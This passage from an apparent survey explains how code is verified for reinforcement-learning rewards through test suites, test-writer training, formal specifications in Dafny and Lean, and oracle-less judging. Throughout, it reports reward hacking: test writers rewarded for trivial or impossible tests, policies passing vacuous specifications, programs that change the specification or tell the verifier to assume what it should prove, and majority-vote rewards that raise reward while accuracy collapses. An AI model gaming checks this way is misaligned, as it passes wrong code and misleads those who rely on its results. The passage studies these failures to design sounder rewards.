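Random inputs alone can miss a class of mistakes. Suppose a task asks for the total distance from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program follows each path separately, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. Random trees are shallow, so the program finishes quickly. If the tree is one long chain, the time grows with the square of the number of nodes, and the program can exceed the time limit. A test generator written to catch this flaw produces such a chain.

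### How many tests are enough

If a program is wrong on a share *p* of inputs, it passes *n* independent random tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) reports that the average test suite has 3.1 tests in MBPP and 105.4 in MBPP+, its extended version. The table shows the chance that a wrong program passes suites of about these sizes.

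| Share of inputs on which the program is wrong | Passes 3 tests | Passes 105 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 0.002% |
| 2% | 94% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99.97% | 99% |

To bring the figure for a program that is wrong on 2% of inputs below 1%, the suite needs 228 tests.

These figures are optimistic because real tests are not independent. A person who forgets about empty lists will forget them in every test, and a tool that varies one input produces many tests of the same behaviour. Liu, Xia and colleagues cut HumanEval+ from an average of 764.1 tests per task to 16.1, and the smaller set caught wrong programs about as well, which shows how much tests can overlap. They selected tests based on the faults those tests detected, so 16 random tests would not do as well.

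Errors also differ in how often they appear. Suppose half of the wrong programs fail on 4% of inputs and the other half on 0.01%, an average of about 2%. About half of the wrong programs would then pass 105 independent tests, and nearly all of those would have the rare error. If every wrong program failed on 2% of inputs, about 12% would pass.

Many rare errors occur at a boundary. In the hotel example, a program might use `price < L` where the task requires `price <= L`. This program gives a wrong answer only if a room of another type costs exactly the limit. If each test database contains three rooms, none of the requested type, with prices and the limit drawn at random from the whole numbers 1 to 500, a test exposes the error 0.6% of the time. The program then passes all of 105 such tests 53% of the time. One test with a room priced exactly at the limit always catches the error.

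### Computing the expected outputs

When a reference solution supplies the expected outputs and the reward requires a program to pass every test, one wrong expected output makes the verifier reject every correct program. If each of 105 expected outputs has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole suite has only a 35% chance of being right. Adding tests reduces false positives, but it increases false negatives unless the reference solution is very reliable.

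He and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing solutions. They collect up to eight human-written solutions for each problem and run all of them on every input. If two solutions give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, the pipeline keeps the tests on which they agree. Two programmers could still make the same mistake, but this is less likely than one programmer making it. The method also needs existing solutions, and 32% of the problems He and colleagues collected had none.

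A language model that predicts a test's expected output without running any code may get it wrong. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) therefore checks model-written tests against trusted solutions.

### When several answers are right

Comparing outputs character by character works only if there is one acceptable output. In He and colleagues' collection, 25.4% of problems needed a more flexible check. Some ask for a set whose elements can appear in any order, and others ask for any sequence of moves that reaches a goal. For these problems, a model writes a judging function that takes the input and two outputs and checks whether the outputs are equivalent.

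The judging function has to ignore exactly the differences that do not matter. The hotel search task sets no order, so the function should sort both lists of rooms before comparing them. Converting the lists to sets would also remove duplicates, so a query that returned the same room twice would pass. When a task has many solutions, checking the output's properties is often easier than comparing it with a reference. For a shortest-route task, for example, the function can check that each step follows a real road and that the total length equals the reference solution's.

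Programs with elaborate output can differ from one another in harmless ways, such as in the last digit of a decimal. Yang, Lieret and colleagues checked all 200 ProgramBench tasks for such differences and found five where they could plausibly occur, but no tests that depended on them.

### Removing wrong and trivial tests

A new test can be wrong and reject correct code, or trivial and accept nearly anything. Running it on programs already known to be correct or incorrect exposes both faults. ProgramBench discards any test that the original program fails even once or that a dummy program passes. An automatic checker also flags weak tests, such as those that check only whether the program exited normally, and the agent rewrites them. The dummy passed an average of 18.5% of a task's tests without this checker and 3.7% with it.

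A dummy is easy to reject, so programs that are almost right make a better filter. Mutation testing creates them by making one small change to a correct program, such as replacing `<=` with `<`, which produces the boundary error above in the hotel search. Researchers can also use a model's own mistakes. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a system that generates a pool of faulty programs, writes inputs aimed at them, and keeps a small set of valid tests that exposes as many faults as possible.

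Without a trusted solution, the candidate programs can help identify bad tests. *ACE* (2026) removes tests that every candidate program fails, because the inputs are probably invalid. *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule. It has eight models write eight programs each and runs all 64 on every test. It removes tests that fewer than 10% of the programs pass, because they are probably wrong, and tests that nearly all of them pass, because they are too easy. When several tests give the same results across the programs, it keeps only some of them. A model then looks at programs that the remaining tests do not distinguish and writes new tests to tell them apart.

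The 10% rule can remove good tests of difficult cases, which are often the most important tests for a reward. If only six of the 64 programs handle a difficult case correctly, a valid test of that case has a pass rate of 9.4%, so the filter deletes it.

### Results from automatic pipelines

He and colleagues compared their test suites' verdicts with those from the competitions' own judging systems and official tests. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the suite accepts. The results below are for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an older model. TACO and CodeContests are earlier datasets with their own tests.

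| Test suite | Precision | Recall | Precision on the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 86.0% | 10.8% |
| TACO | 61.0% | 79.0% | 17.8% |
| HardTestGen, only inputs the model wrote directly | 42.4% | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| HardTestGen, with random and category generators | 64.7% | 92.0% | 47.7% |
| HardTestGen, with inputs aimed at flawed solutions | 79.2% | 91.7% | 55.9% |

The generators nearly doubled precision with almost no loss of recall. Even so, on the hardest tasks, 44% of the programs that the full suite accepted were wrong. On programs written by human competitors, HardTestGen had lower precision than TACO (79.1% versus 81.5%), but its recall was 12 percentage points higher.

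To see whether better tests produce a better model, He and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B with TACO's tests and another with HardTestGen's, using the same 5,000 or so problems. With ten attempts at each of 105 new problems, the original model solved 59, the TACO-trained model solved 60, and the HardTestGen-trained model solved 68. With one attempt, the differences were much smaller. The original model solved 38.5%, the TACO-trained model 37.0%, and the HardTestGen-trained model 39.4%.

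*Themis* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) uses a similar design. It extracts the input constraints from the problem statement, has a model write input generators, and filters out inputs that break the constraints. It then removes tests that don't add to the suite's ability to detect errors. The suites caught 95% of errors, and models trained with them improved by 3–5% on three benchmarks, about as much as models trained with manually curated suites.

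Ruan and colleagues' test suites grew from about 11 tests per problem to 35 over three rounds of additions, and the share of candidate programs that passed fell from 43.8% to 31.2%. The drop alone does not show that the suites improved, because wrong tests would also lower the pass rate. Better evidence is that Qwen3-4B gained an average of 4.2 points on four benchmarks after training on the finished dataset.

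### Training a model to write tests

Reinforcement learning can also train the test writer, but the reward needs careful design. If the test writer earns a reward whenever correct code passes its test, it can write a test that searches an empty hotel and expects an empty list. This test is valid, but all three queries from the hotel example pass it. If the test writer instead earns a reward whenever a program fails, it can write tests with impossible answers.

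Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CURE, which trains one model to write both code and tests. It needs no reference solutions, but it does need some trusted tests for each task. The model writes a batch of programs, and those that pass all the trusted tests count as correct. The reward for a new test then depends on how it treats the batch:

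- If it accepts every correct program, its reward is the number of wrong programs it rejects.
- If it rejects any correct program, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs it accepts.

Suppose three programs are correct and five are wrong. A test that accepts all three correct programs and rejects four of the wrong ones scores 4. A test that rejects a correct program and accepts two wrong ones scores −2. A test that accepts every program scores 0.

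Wang and colleagues derived this reward from an analysis of what happens when a system picks the program that passes the most generated tests. They assume that a correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. Let *p*ᵤ be the chance that a test is right, *p*₀₁ the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and *p*₀₀ the chance that it passes a wrong test. More tests help only if

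*μ* = *p*ᵤ(1 − *p*₀₁) − (1 − *p*ᵤ)*p*₀₀

is positive. For example, let 80 of 100 tests be right, and let a wrong program pass 90% of the right tests and half of the wrong ones. It passes 82 tests on average and the correct program passes 80, so the system will tend to choose the wrong program, and more tests will make this more likely. With CURE, models of 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.3% in code accuracy, and by 9.0% when they used their own tests to choose among several attempts.

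*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) introduces UTRL, which needs a reference solution for each task instead of trusted tests. UTRL removes the tests that the reference solution fails, then rewards the tester for the share of another model's programs that fail at least one remaining test. If four of six programs fail, this part of the reward is 0.67. The rest of the reward is the number of valid tests divided by the size of the suite or by a set minimum, whichever is larger. If the minimum is ten, a suite of one trivial, valid test earns 0.1 for this second part instead of the 1 it would earn without a minimum.

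Lee and colleagues used the tests to choose among several programs for each task. Tests from their trained Qwen3-4B raised accuracy 3.1 times as much as tests from the same model before training. A coding model trained on the generated tests did about as well as one trained on the dataset's own tests.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, found that a small model rarely gets a reward if every test must be both correct and able to expose a wrong program, which leaves GRPO with little to learn from. Their method, Test Cases Scaling, therefore starts with an easier goal. The model gets a reward of 1 if the reference solution produces the output it predicted and the test isn't copied from an example in the task. Once about 75% of the model's tests are correct, a test gets a reward of 1 only if a recent wrong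 program also fails it.

Training raised the share of problems that the seven-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt on the LiveCodeBench benchmark from 28.6% to 37.0%. When the trained model wrote 32 programs and used its own tests to choose one, it solved 48.8%, or 54.8% when it also used the benchmark's public tests. The tester writes only one test at a time because Xu and colleagues found that simple rewards for a whole set, such as the number of correct tests, encouraged reward hacking.

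In both CURE and Test Cases Scaling, the same model writes code and tests, but only trusted tests determine the reward for its code. If the model's own tests determined that reward, it could earn it by writing easy tests. *Code-A1* (2026) describes another safeguard, which is to train separate models for coding and testing and reward the tester when the coder's program fails.

*CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewards its tester, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, for coverage instead of for rejecting wrong programs. The tester loses 2 points for a test that crashes on a correct solution, and up to 2 for one that runs but expects the wrong output. A passing test earns more if it runs more of the program's branches, the alternative paths created by conditions such as `if`. Shi and colleagues found that a reward proportional to coverage led to tests of ordinary cases only, so they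 replaced the coverage *c* with (e^(*αc*) − 1)/(e^*α* − 1). With *α* = 3, a test that covers half of the branches earns 0.18 and one that covers all of them earns 1, so most of the reward is for reaching the rare branches. Tests for complicated programs also earn more.

CVeDRL's tests were valid up to 29% more often than GPT-3.5's and covered up to 15% more branches, but GPT-3.5 is a very old model. Coverage is also an indirect goal, because a test can run the line containing `price < L` without including a room priced at the limit.

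### Testing the tests on many patches

Most of these results are for short, self-contained problems. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, examined tests that models write for changes to real software. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks, with an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong patches per task, and used each task's official tests to decide which were correct. They then asked 12 combinations of a model and an agent to write a test suite for each issue. These are the results for four of them:

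| Model | Fails on the old code and passes with the reference patch | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Meets the first condition and judges every patch correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 40.6% | 80.2% | 6.0% |

The suites that GPT-5.6-sol wrote passed SWE-bench's before-and-after check on 59.3% of tasks, but they also accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one on only 9.2%. That standard is very strict, since a suite that judged each patch correctly 98% of the time, independently, would get all 134 patches right on only about 7% of tasks. Lu and colleagues also made the task set harder by removing tasks that were easy for current models. But strictness doesn't fully explain the low score, because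 GPT-5.6-sol's suites rejected half of the correct patches on average. If used as a reward, they would often penalise a policy for solving the task.

One of its suites tested patches for a bug in the Caddy web server, which failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed several addresses. The suite passed the before-and-after check, but it did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a wrong patch. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a correct patch. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so the official tests also went beyond the written task. Some of the disagreements that Lu and colleagues counted may therefore come from faults in the official tests.

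Lu and colleagues also used these measurements to choose training examples for a 30-billion-parameter model, selecting demonstrations whose tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. With a larger set of these, the share of tasks on which the model's test suites made no errors roughly tripled, and the model got better at repairing software.

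## Writing a formal specification for each task

Formal verification covers every allowed input, not only the sample in a test suite. Someone writes the specification in logic, and the policy writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A proof checker accepts the program only if the proof is complete.

### How a proof checker works

The function that returns the lowest room price looks like this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

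```
method Lowest(prices: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires prices.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < prices.Length ==> m <= prices[k]
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < prices.Length && m == prices[k]
{
  m := prices[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < prices.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= prices.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> m <= prices[k]
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && m == prices[k]
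  {
    if prices[i] < m { m := prices[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which limits the inputs the program has to handle. This one excludes empty arrays. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which state what must be true of the output. Here, no price may be lower than `m`, and `m` must be one of the prices.

Dafny has to prove the postconditions for arrays of every length, so it can't simply follow the loop from start to finish. It relies on loop invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every pass through the loop. In this program, they state that `m` is the lowest of the first `i` prices. The proof has three steps:

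1. The invariants hold before the first pass, when `i` is 1 and `m` is the first price.
2. If they hold before a pass, they still hold after it.
3. When the loop ends, `i` equals the length of the array, so the invariants imply the postconditions.

Dafny also checks that the program never reads outside the array and that the loop ends. It passes each of these checks, called a proof obligation, to an SMT solver, a program that proves logical formulas automatically. If the solver fails to prove any obligation, Dafny rejects the program, even a correct one. Without the second invariant, for example, the function would still return the lowest price, but Dafny could not prove it, so a reward based on Dafny's result would be a false negative.

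Verus works similarly for programs written in Rust. In Lean, a person or model usually builds the proof step by step, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks it. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, explain that automatic verifiers give fast feedback but fail when the solver can't find a proof, while Lean can express more but takes more work. Their system runs inside Lean and combines the two approaches. For a program that detects non-prime numbers, it generated 15 obligations and proved 14 automatically. The remaining one was a fact of number theory that needed a proof written in Lean.

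Dafny could check a program that finds the highest price in the same way, but that task would need its own specification, with `>=` instead of `<=` in the first postcondition. The program above would fail that specification.

### A sorting specification that accepts an empty list

A first attempt at a specification for sorting might require only that the output be in order:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
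  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  return [];
}
```

Dafny accepts this program, which returns an empty list for every input. An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, so the proof is valid and the program is useless. The specification also has to require that the output be a permutation of the input:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records which values a list contains and how often each occurs, but not their order. For the input [3, 1, 3], the output must now contain one 1 and two 3s. Dafny therefore rejects a program that returns the empty list, and the policy has to write one that sorts. The policy also has to prove more, because the invariants must establish that no step loses or adds an element.

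Other conditions that look reasonable are too weak or too strong:

| Condition added to "in order" | Outputs accepted for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|
| None | Any ordered list, including [] |
| Same length as the input | Any three ordered numbers, including [0, 0, 0] |
| Same values as the input, ignoring repeats | [1, 3], among others |
| Permutation of the input | Only [1, 3, 3] |
| Permutation of the input, with every element larger than the one before | None |

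The last row results from writing `<` instead of `<=` in the ordering condition. No program can then satisfy the specification on a list with duplicates, so the verifier rejects every correct sorting program. An impossible precondition has the opposite effect and makes the specification vacuous. For example, if the precondition required the input's length to be negative, every program would pass because no input could meet that requirement.

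### Testing a specification

A specification can be tested much like a program. The simplest method is to use the verifier to check programs known to be wrong against it, such as one that returns an empty list and one that drops duplicates. If the verifier accepts any of them, the specification is too weak.

Feng and colleagues test specifications before anyone writes the program. For each example of an input and its right output, their system makes three checks:

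- The precondition allows the input.
- The postcondition accepts the right output.
- A random search finds no other output that the postcondition accepts.

One task asks whether an array is a sorted array that someone has rotated. The draft specification stated that the array has this property if the program returns true. For the array [1, 2, 3], the search found that the postcondition also accepted false, so a program that always returned false would have passed. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixes the error. The third check works only when a task has a single right output.

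*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses examples of wrong answers as well as right ones, so it also works for tasks with several right outputs. It compiles each Verus specification into a program that can run on test cases, then checks that the program accepts valid inputs and right outputs and rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the cases come from the competition site Codeforces, where competitors write "hacks", inputs designed to break other people's solutions. The hacks exposed faults that the official tests missed.

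A tester can check that a specification isn't vacuous by looking for an input that the precondition allows and a program that meets the specification. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whole software projects in Lean, also lets agents submit a formal proof that no program can meet a specification, or that several specifications contradict one another. These proofs uncovered errors that human reviewers had missed. They can't detect every fault, because a specification that a program can meet may still describe the wrong task, as the first sorting specification does.

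Proving a new specification equivalent to a trusted one does not always show that they describe the same task. CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 HumanEval problems adapted to Lean, requires a proof that any program meeting one specification also meets the other. If no program can meet either, this is true automatically, whatever the two specifications are about. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found two such equivalences and recommend verifying an actual program against each specification to rule them out.

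### How often specifications are wrong

Sosso and colleagues ran three AI agents on all of CLEVER and found faults in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. In 48 cases, the writer had expressed the requirement incorrectly in Lean. A common mistake was writing "P and Q" where the task meant "if P, then Q". For example, "if the list is not empty, return its first element" becomes "the list is not empty, and the program returns its first element", which no program can satisfy for an empty list.

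Failed proofs exposed only about half of these faults. Each agent wrote programs and proved them correct against 24 to 34 of the faulty specifications. Those proofs would have earned rewards, although the specifications did not describe the tasks properly.

Feng and colleagues ran random tests and found defects in about 10% of the reference specifications in CLEVER and in VERINA, a set of 189 Lean programming tasks. The tests flagged 18 entries in CLEVER, far fewer than the later audit did, so passing such tests is limited evidence that a specification is right.

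Translating specifications between languages introduces more errors. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, many of them translated by language models. They inspected a sample of tasks that models had solved and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

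Benchmarks for formal mathematics have similar problems. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) ran automatic checks on five of them and reported 4,833 findings, 398 of which have a machine-checkable proof of the fault. These figures are not error rates, because most findings are warnings that need human review, and the same fault can appear several times across the 13 benchmark versions that the audit counted separately. More than half of the proven faults came from one benchmark, ProverBench.

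Some of these hazards also apply to code. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negative values, 2 − 3 equals 0. A specification that uses these numbers to subtract a discount from a room price would therefore give 0 without warning if the discount exceeded the price.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also showed that faulty statements can make a model look worse. Two theorem-proving models solved none of 20 problems with proven faults. After corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak can make a model look better, because they are easier to prove.

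Models can write specifications, but not yet reliably. Agarwal and colleagues tested models on 581 Codeforces problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every check for 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models did so for 51% to 58%. The models often failed on problems that they could solve in ordinary code. When a language model reviewed the specifications, it missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

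A reward that depends on automatic translation inherits these errors. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses such a reward for mathematical answers. One model writes up to eight formal versions of a problem and its proposed answer, a second selects one that matches the original, and a third makes up to 16 attempts to prove it. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5%, so about 15% of the accepted answers are wrong even though their formal versions were proved. Training with this reward still worked about as well as training with rewards based on the true answers. For one model, the average scores across nine benchmarks were 35.40 and 35.56, respectively.

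### How well models write verified code

Models have improved quickly at writing code and proofs when someone else supplies the specification. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues found that 82% of their tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean were solved by at least one of the models they tried. The best model solved 15% of VERINA's tasks in Lean. *P³* (2026) reported 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 with ordinary Lean tools, and 74.6% when the model planned the program and its proof together. The experiments gave the models different tools and numbers of attempts, so newer models account for only part of the improvement.

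| Benchmark | What the model writes | Earlier result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Code and proof | 15% | 75% |
| CLEVER | Specification, code and proof | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 |
| VeriSoftBench, 100-task subset | Proof | 65 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Vero | Code and proof for a whole project | None | 27 of 43 |

Faults in the CLEVER benchmark kept scores on it low. The best agent wrote a program and proved it correct for 92.3% of the 78 tasks that had sound reference specifications and no other defects.

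VeriSoftBench consists of proofs from real software projects. Lwin ran the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on 100 of its tasks (*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, 2026). Without special proof tools, the agents solved 93 to 100, usually for about a dollar per task. When Lwin allowed only Lean's standard axioms, the totals fell to between 82 and 89, because some proofs relied on unfinished proofs elsewhere in the projects or on results the kernel had not checked.

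Whole projects are harder than individual specifications. On Vero, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The specifications it failed to prove often depended on shared facts about several parts of a project, and the model had not worked out those facts.

### Training on a proof checker's feedback

*Re:Form* (2025) aimed to reduce the need for human-written examples by using Dafny's verifier to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. A simple version of this reward is 1 if the program verifies and 0 if it doesn't. At first, most attempts fail because the model has to get both the code and the proof right, so in many GRPO groups every attempt gets 0 and the group provides no signal.

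Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, therefore give partial credit for each obligation that the verifier can prove. They sort obligations into categories, such as postconditions and array safety. If a task has *N* obligations in a category and the verifier reports *e* failures, the category's score is

*r* = max(0, *N* − *e*) / *N*

The partial credit Ω is a weighted average of these scores. In code generation, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety checks 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. Ma and colleagues fix *N* before the model starts, so it can't raise its score by adding trivial obligations. The full reward is:

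- Ω + 2 for a program that verifies completely without changing the specification.
- Ω, which lies between 0 and 1, for an honest partial attempt.
- Ω − 1 for a program that changes the specification.
- At most −2 for a program that tells the verifier to assume something it should prove.

Suppose the sorting task has two obligations, one for order and one for permutation. A program that always returns an empty list meets only the order obligation and gets a reward of 0.5, while a verified sorting program gets 3. This partial credit helps training when some attempts are closer to a solution than others, but it can also reinforce a wrong program. If every other program in a group fails to compile and gets 0, GRPO will make the model more likely to write the program that returns an empty list.

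Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model with this reward on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. These are the shares of new tasks for which it wrote a verified program:

| Training | Verified programs |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 53.2% |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 71.0% |
| Reward with partial credit | 93.5% |

They chose the best version of each trained model by its score on these same tasks, so those scores are probably somewhat too high. The model also improved on tasks in Verus, from 17.2% to 36.6%, although its training included no Verus or Rust.

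Proof-writing remained a weakness. When Ma and colleagues gave the untrained model correct programs without proofs, it wrote successful proofs for 67.4% of them. Relying on the verifier's verdict alone would therefore have meant rejecting about a third of these correct programs. Training raised the success rate to 76.7%, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.7. To reduce such false negatives, they trained a separate model to write proofs. During code generation, this second model rewrote the proof for each submitted program, and the policy received the better of the two scores. This added 4.8 percentage points on DafnyBench.

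### When a specification is worth writing

The main advantage of a specification is that a proof covers every input the specification allows, including those no test would try. With the right specification, the hotel search that uses `<` instead of `<=` for the price limit can't pass a sound proof checker, because there is no valid proof that it is correct.

Cost is becoming a weaker objection to proofs. Lwin also gave coding agents proof tools and an automatic reviewer. With these, Claude Opus 5 proved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a mathematics competition benchmark, for an average of $4.72 each. With some human guidance, GPT-6 Astra completed a software-verification task that took about 28,600 lines of Lean. Writing the specification still takes work. The median specification has 16 lines in DafnyBench, but 117 in SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on repairs to real Python projects.

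Stating what the user wants is the harder problem. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the distance between an informal request and precise program behaviour the "intent gap". A mistake in a specification can affect every input, rather than just the one input covered by a faulty test. If the specification is too weak, the model being trained can repeatedly earn the full reward for the wrong program.

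Specifications also leave out properties that people take for granted. The sorting specification accepts a program that takes hours to sort a long list. In five of the runs on Vero, an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one because it was easier to verify. The new programs met all their specifications. A test with a time limit could have caught any that were too slow.

For large software, the proof may not apply to the code that people use. In SWE-Proof, Ma and colleagues asked the model to repair the real project and to prove the correctness of a separate Python program that represents the required behaviour. After training, 88.1% of the separate programs passed verification, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed the project's tests.

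Formal specifications are therefore most useful for tasks whose requirements are short and precise but whose programs are easy to get wrong, such as sorting and operations on data structures. For other tasks, a partial specification can help. Lahiri describes a range of options, from a few tests that settle likely misunderstandings to a full specification with a proof. A specification that can run, like those of Agarwal and colleagues, can also serve as a test oracle. For example, a sorting specification can check a program's output on thousands of lists without a reference solution or a proof from the policy.

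## Judging code without tests or a specification

Tests and specifications both require someone to work out, for each task, what a correct program does. Several groups of researchers have tried to avoid that work by building a judge that can take any task description and any program. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) explains why: checks against a trusted oracle are highly precise, but they don't help when there is no oracle. These judges rely on agreement between programs, relations between runs of one program, or a language model's reading of the code.

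### Agreement between programs

Suppose a model writes two programs for the same task, and they give different outputs for the same input. If only one output can be right, at least one of the programs is wrong, and nobody has to know the right output to draw that conclusion. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, used this idea to measure errors without an oracle:

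1. A model writes ten programs from one task description.
2. A fuzzer makes 1,000 inputs by varying a few examples.
3. For each input, the method picks two of the programs at random and compares their outputs.
4. The share of inputs on which the outputs differ is the model's incoherence on the task.

Incoherence sets a minimum for the error rate. Let *E* be the probability that a randomly chosen program gives the wrong output on a random input, and let *I* be the probability that two independently chosen programs give different outputs. Whenever the outputs differ, the first program is wrong, the second is wrong, or both are. Each is wrong with probability *E*, so

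*I* ≤ *E* + *E*, and therefore *E* ≥ *I*/2.

If the programs disagree on 30% of inputs, for example, they are wrong at least 15% of the time on average. Even a single disagreement proves that the model makes mistakes on the task, because correct programs would never disagree.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval and used the reference solutions to find the tasks on which each model made errors. On average, incoherence flagged 69% of those tasks on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval. A flag shows that at least one of the ten programs for that task is wrong, but not which one.

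The method raised no false alarms, which the inequality guarantees when each input has exactly one right output. Many tasks allow more than one right output. The hotel search, for example, does not specify an order for the rooms, so someone still has to tell the method to ignore order.

Comparing more programs per task catches more errors. With GPT-4o on MBPP, comparing two programs per task caught 40% of the faulty tasks, ten caught 72% and fifty caught 81%. However, agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than disagreement is of error. On tasks where the programs never disagreed, the mean error rate was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% across all tasks.

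### A misreading that every program shares

Incoherence cannot reveal a mistake that all the programs make. Suppose that some of ten programs for the hotel search join the conditions with AND and the others correctly use OR. Suppose also that the two queries return different rooms on 80% of the test inputs.

| Programs with AND | Programs with OR | Incoherence | Minimum error rate | True error rate |
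|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 33.6% | 16.8% | 24% |
| 7 | 3 | 33.6% | 16.8% | 56% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

In the last row, the model has misread the task in the same way every time. This could easily happen, because many travel sites narrow a search with each condition the visitor adds. All ten programs therefore agree on all 1,000 inputs, and testing more inputs would not reveal the mistake. The first two rows have the same incoherence, although one error rate is more than twice the other, because incoherence does not show which group of programs is right.

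This becomes a serious problem if agreement is the reward. In the second row, a reward of 1 for matching the majority and 0 otherwise would give GRPO advantages of 0.65 to the seven wrong programs and −1.53 to the three right ones. The policy would learn to write AND every time, and its average reward would rise from 0.7 to 1. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with majority-vote rewards in which the share of correct answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

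A single model often produces consistent but wrong solutions, so Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, tried to make shared mistakes less likely by comparing programs from several models. On LiveCodeBench, their measure tracked correctness more closely than a single-model measure. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured how much the programs' behaviour differs, not only whether it differs. Neither method can find an error that all the programs share.

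A model can still repeat an error when it checks its program with a different kind of evidence, such as a postcondition. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes a LiveCodeBench task for which a model independently wrote a program and a postcondition to check it. Both contained the same error, so the wrong program passed. Different models can also make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the votes of nine leading judge models carry about as much information as two independent votes.

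### Relations between runs of one program

Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should, without knowing the right output for either input. For example, a function that returns the lowest price in a list must return the same price after the tester shuffles the list. In property-based testing, the tester states a property that every output should have, and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. For the hotel search, one property is that every room it returns exists in the database.

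Some relations apply to many programs, and others only to a particular task:

| Relation | Where it applies | OR query | AND query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a search returns the same rooms | Most programs that only read data | Holds | Holds |
| Raising the price limit never removes a room | Most searches with a maximum price | Holds | Holds |
| Changing the room type never removes a room within the price limit | Searches that join type and price with "or" | Holds | Fails |

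Only the last relation exposes the wrong query, and a tester must know that the task requires OR before choosing it. If the task instead required rooms that meet both conditions, a correct program would violate the same relation.

No fully general relation could reject the AND query, because the query is correct for another task and such a relation must hold for every correct program. For the same reason, no checker can judge the `choose` function from its code alone. Even the first relation in the table has exceptions, since a program that simulates dice should not always return the same result.

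Task-specific relations are also easy to satisfy by accident. A program that returns every room in the database passes all three checks in the table, and so does one that returns no rooms. To exclude both programs, the tester would have to add properties, such as that every returned room meets at least one condition and every omitted room meets neither, but those two properties together are the specification.

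### Reward models that read the code

A reward model is a language model that outputs a score instead of text. It can score a program without running it, but it first has to learn from examples of good and bad code.

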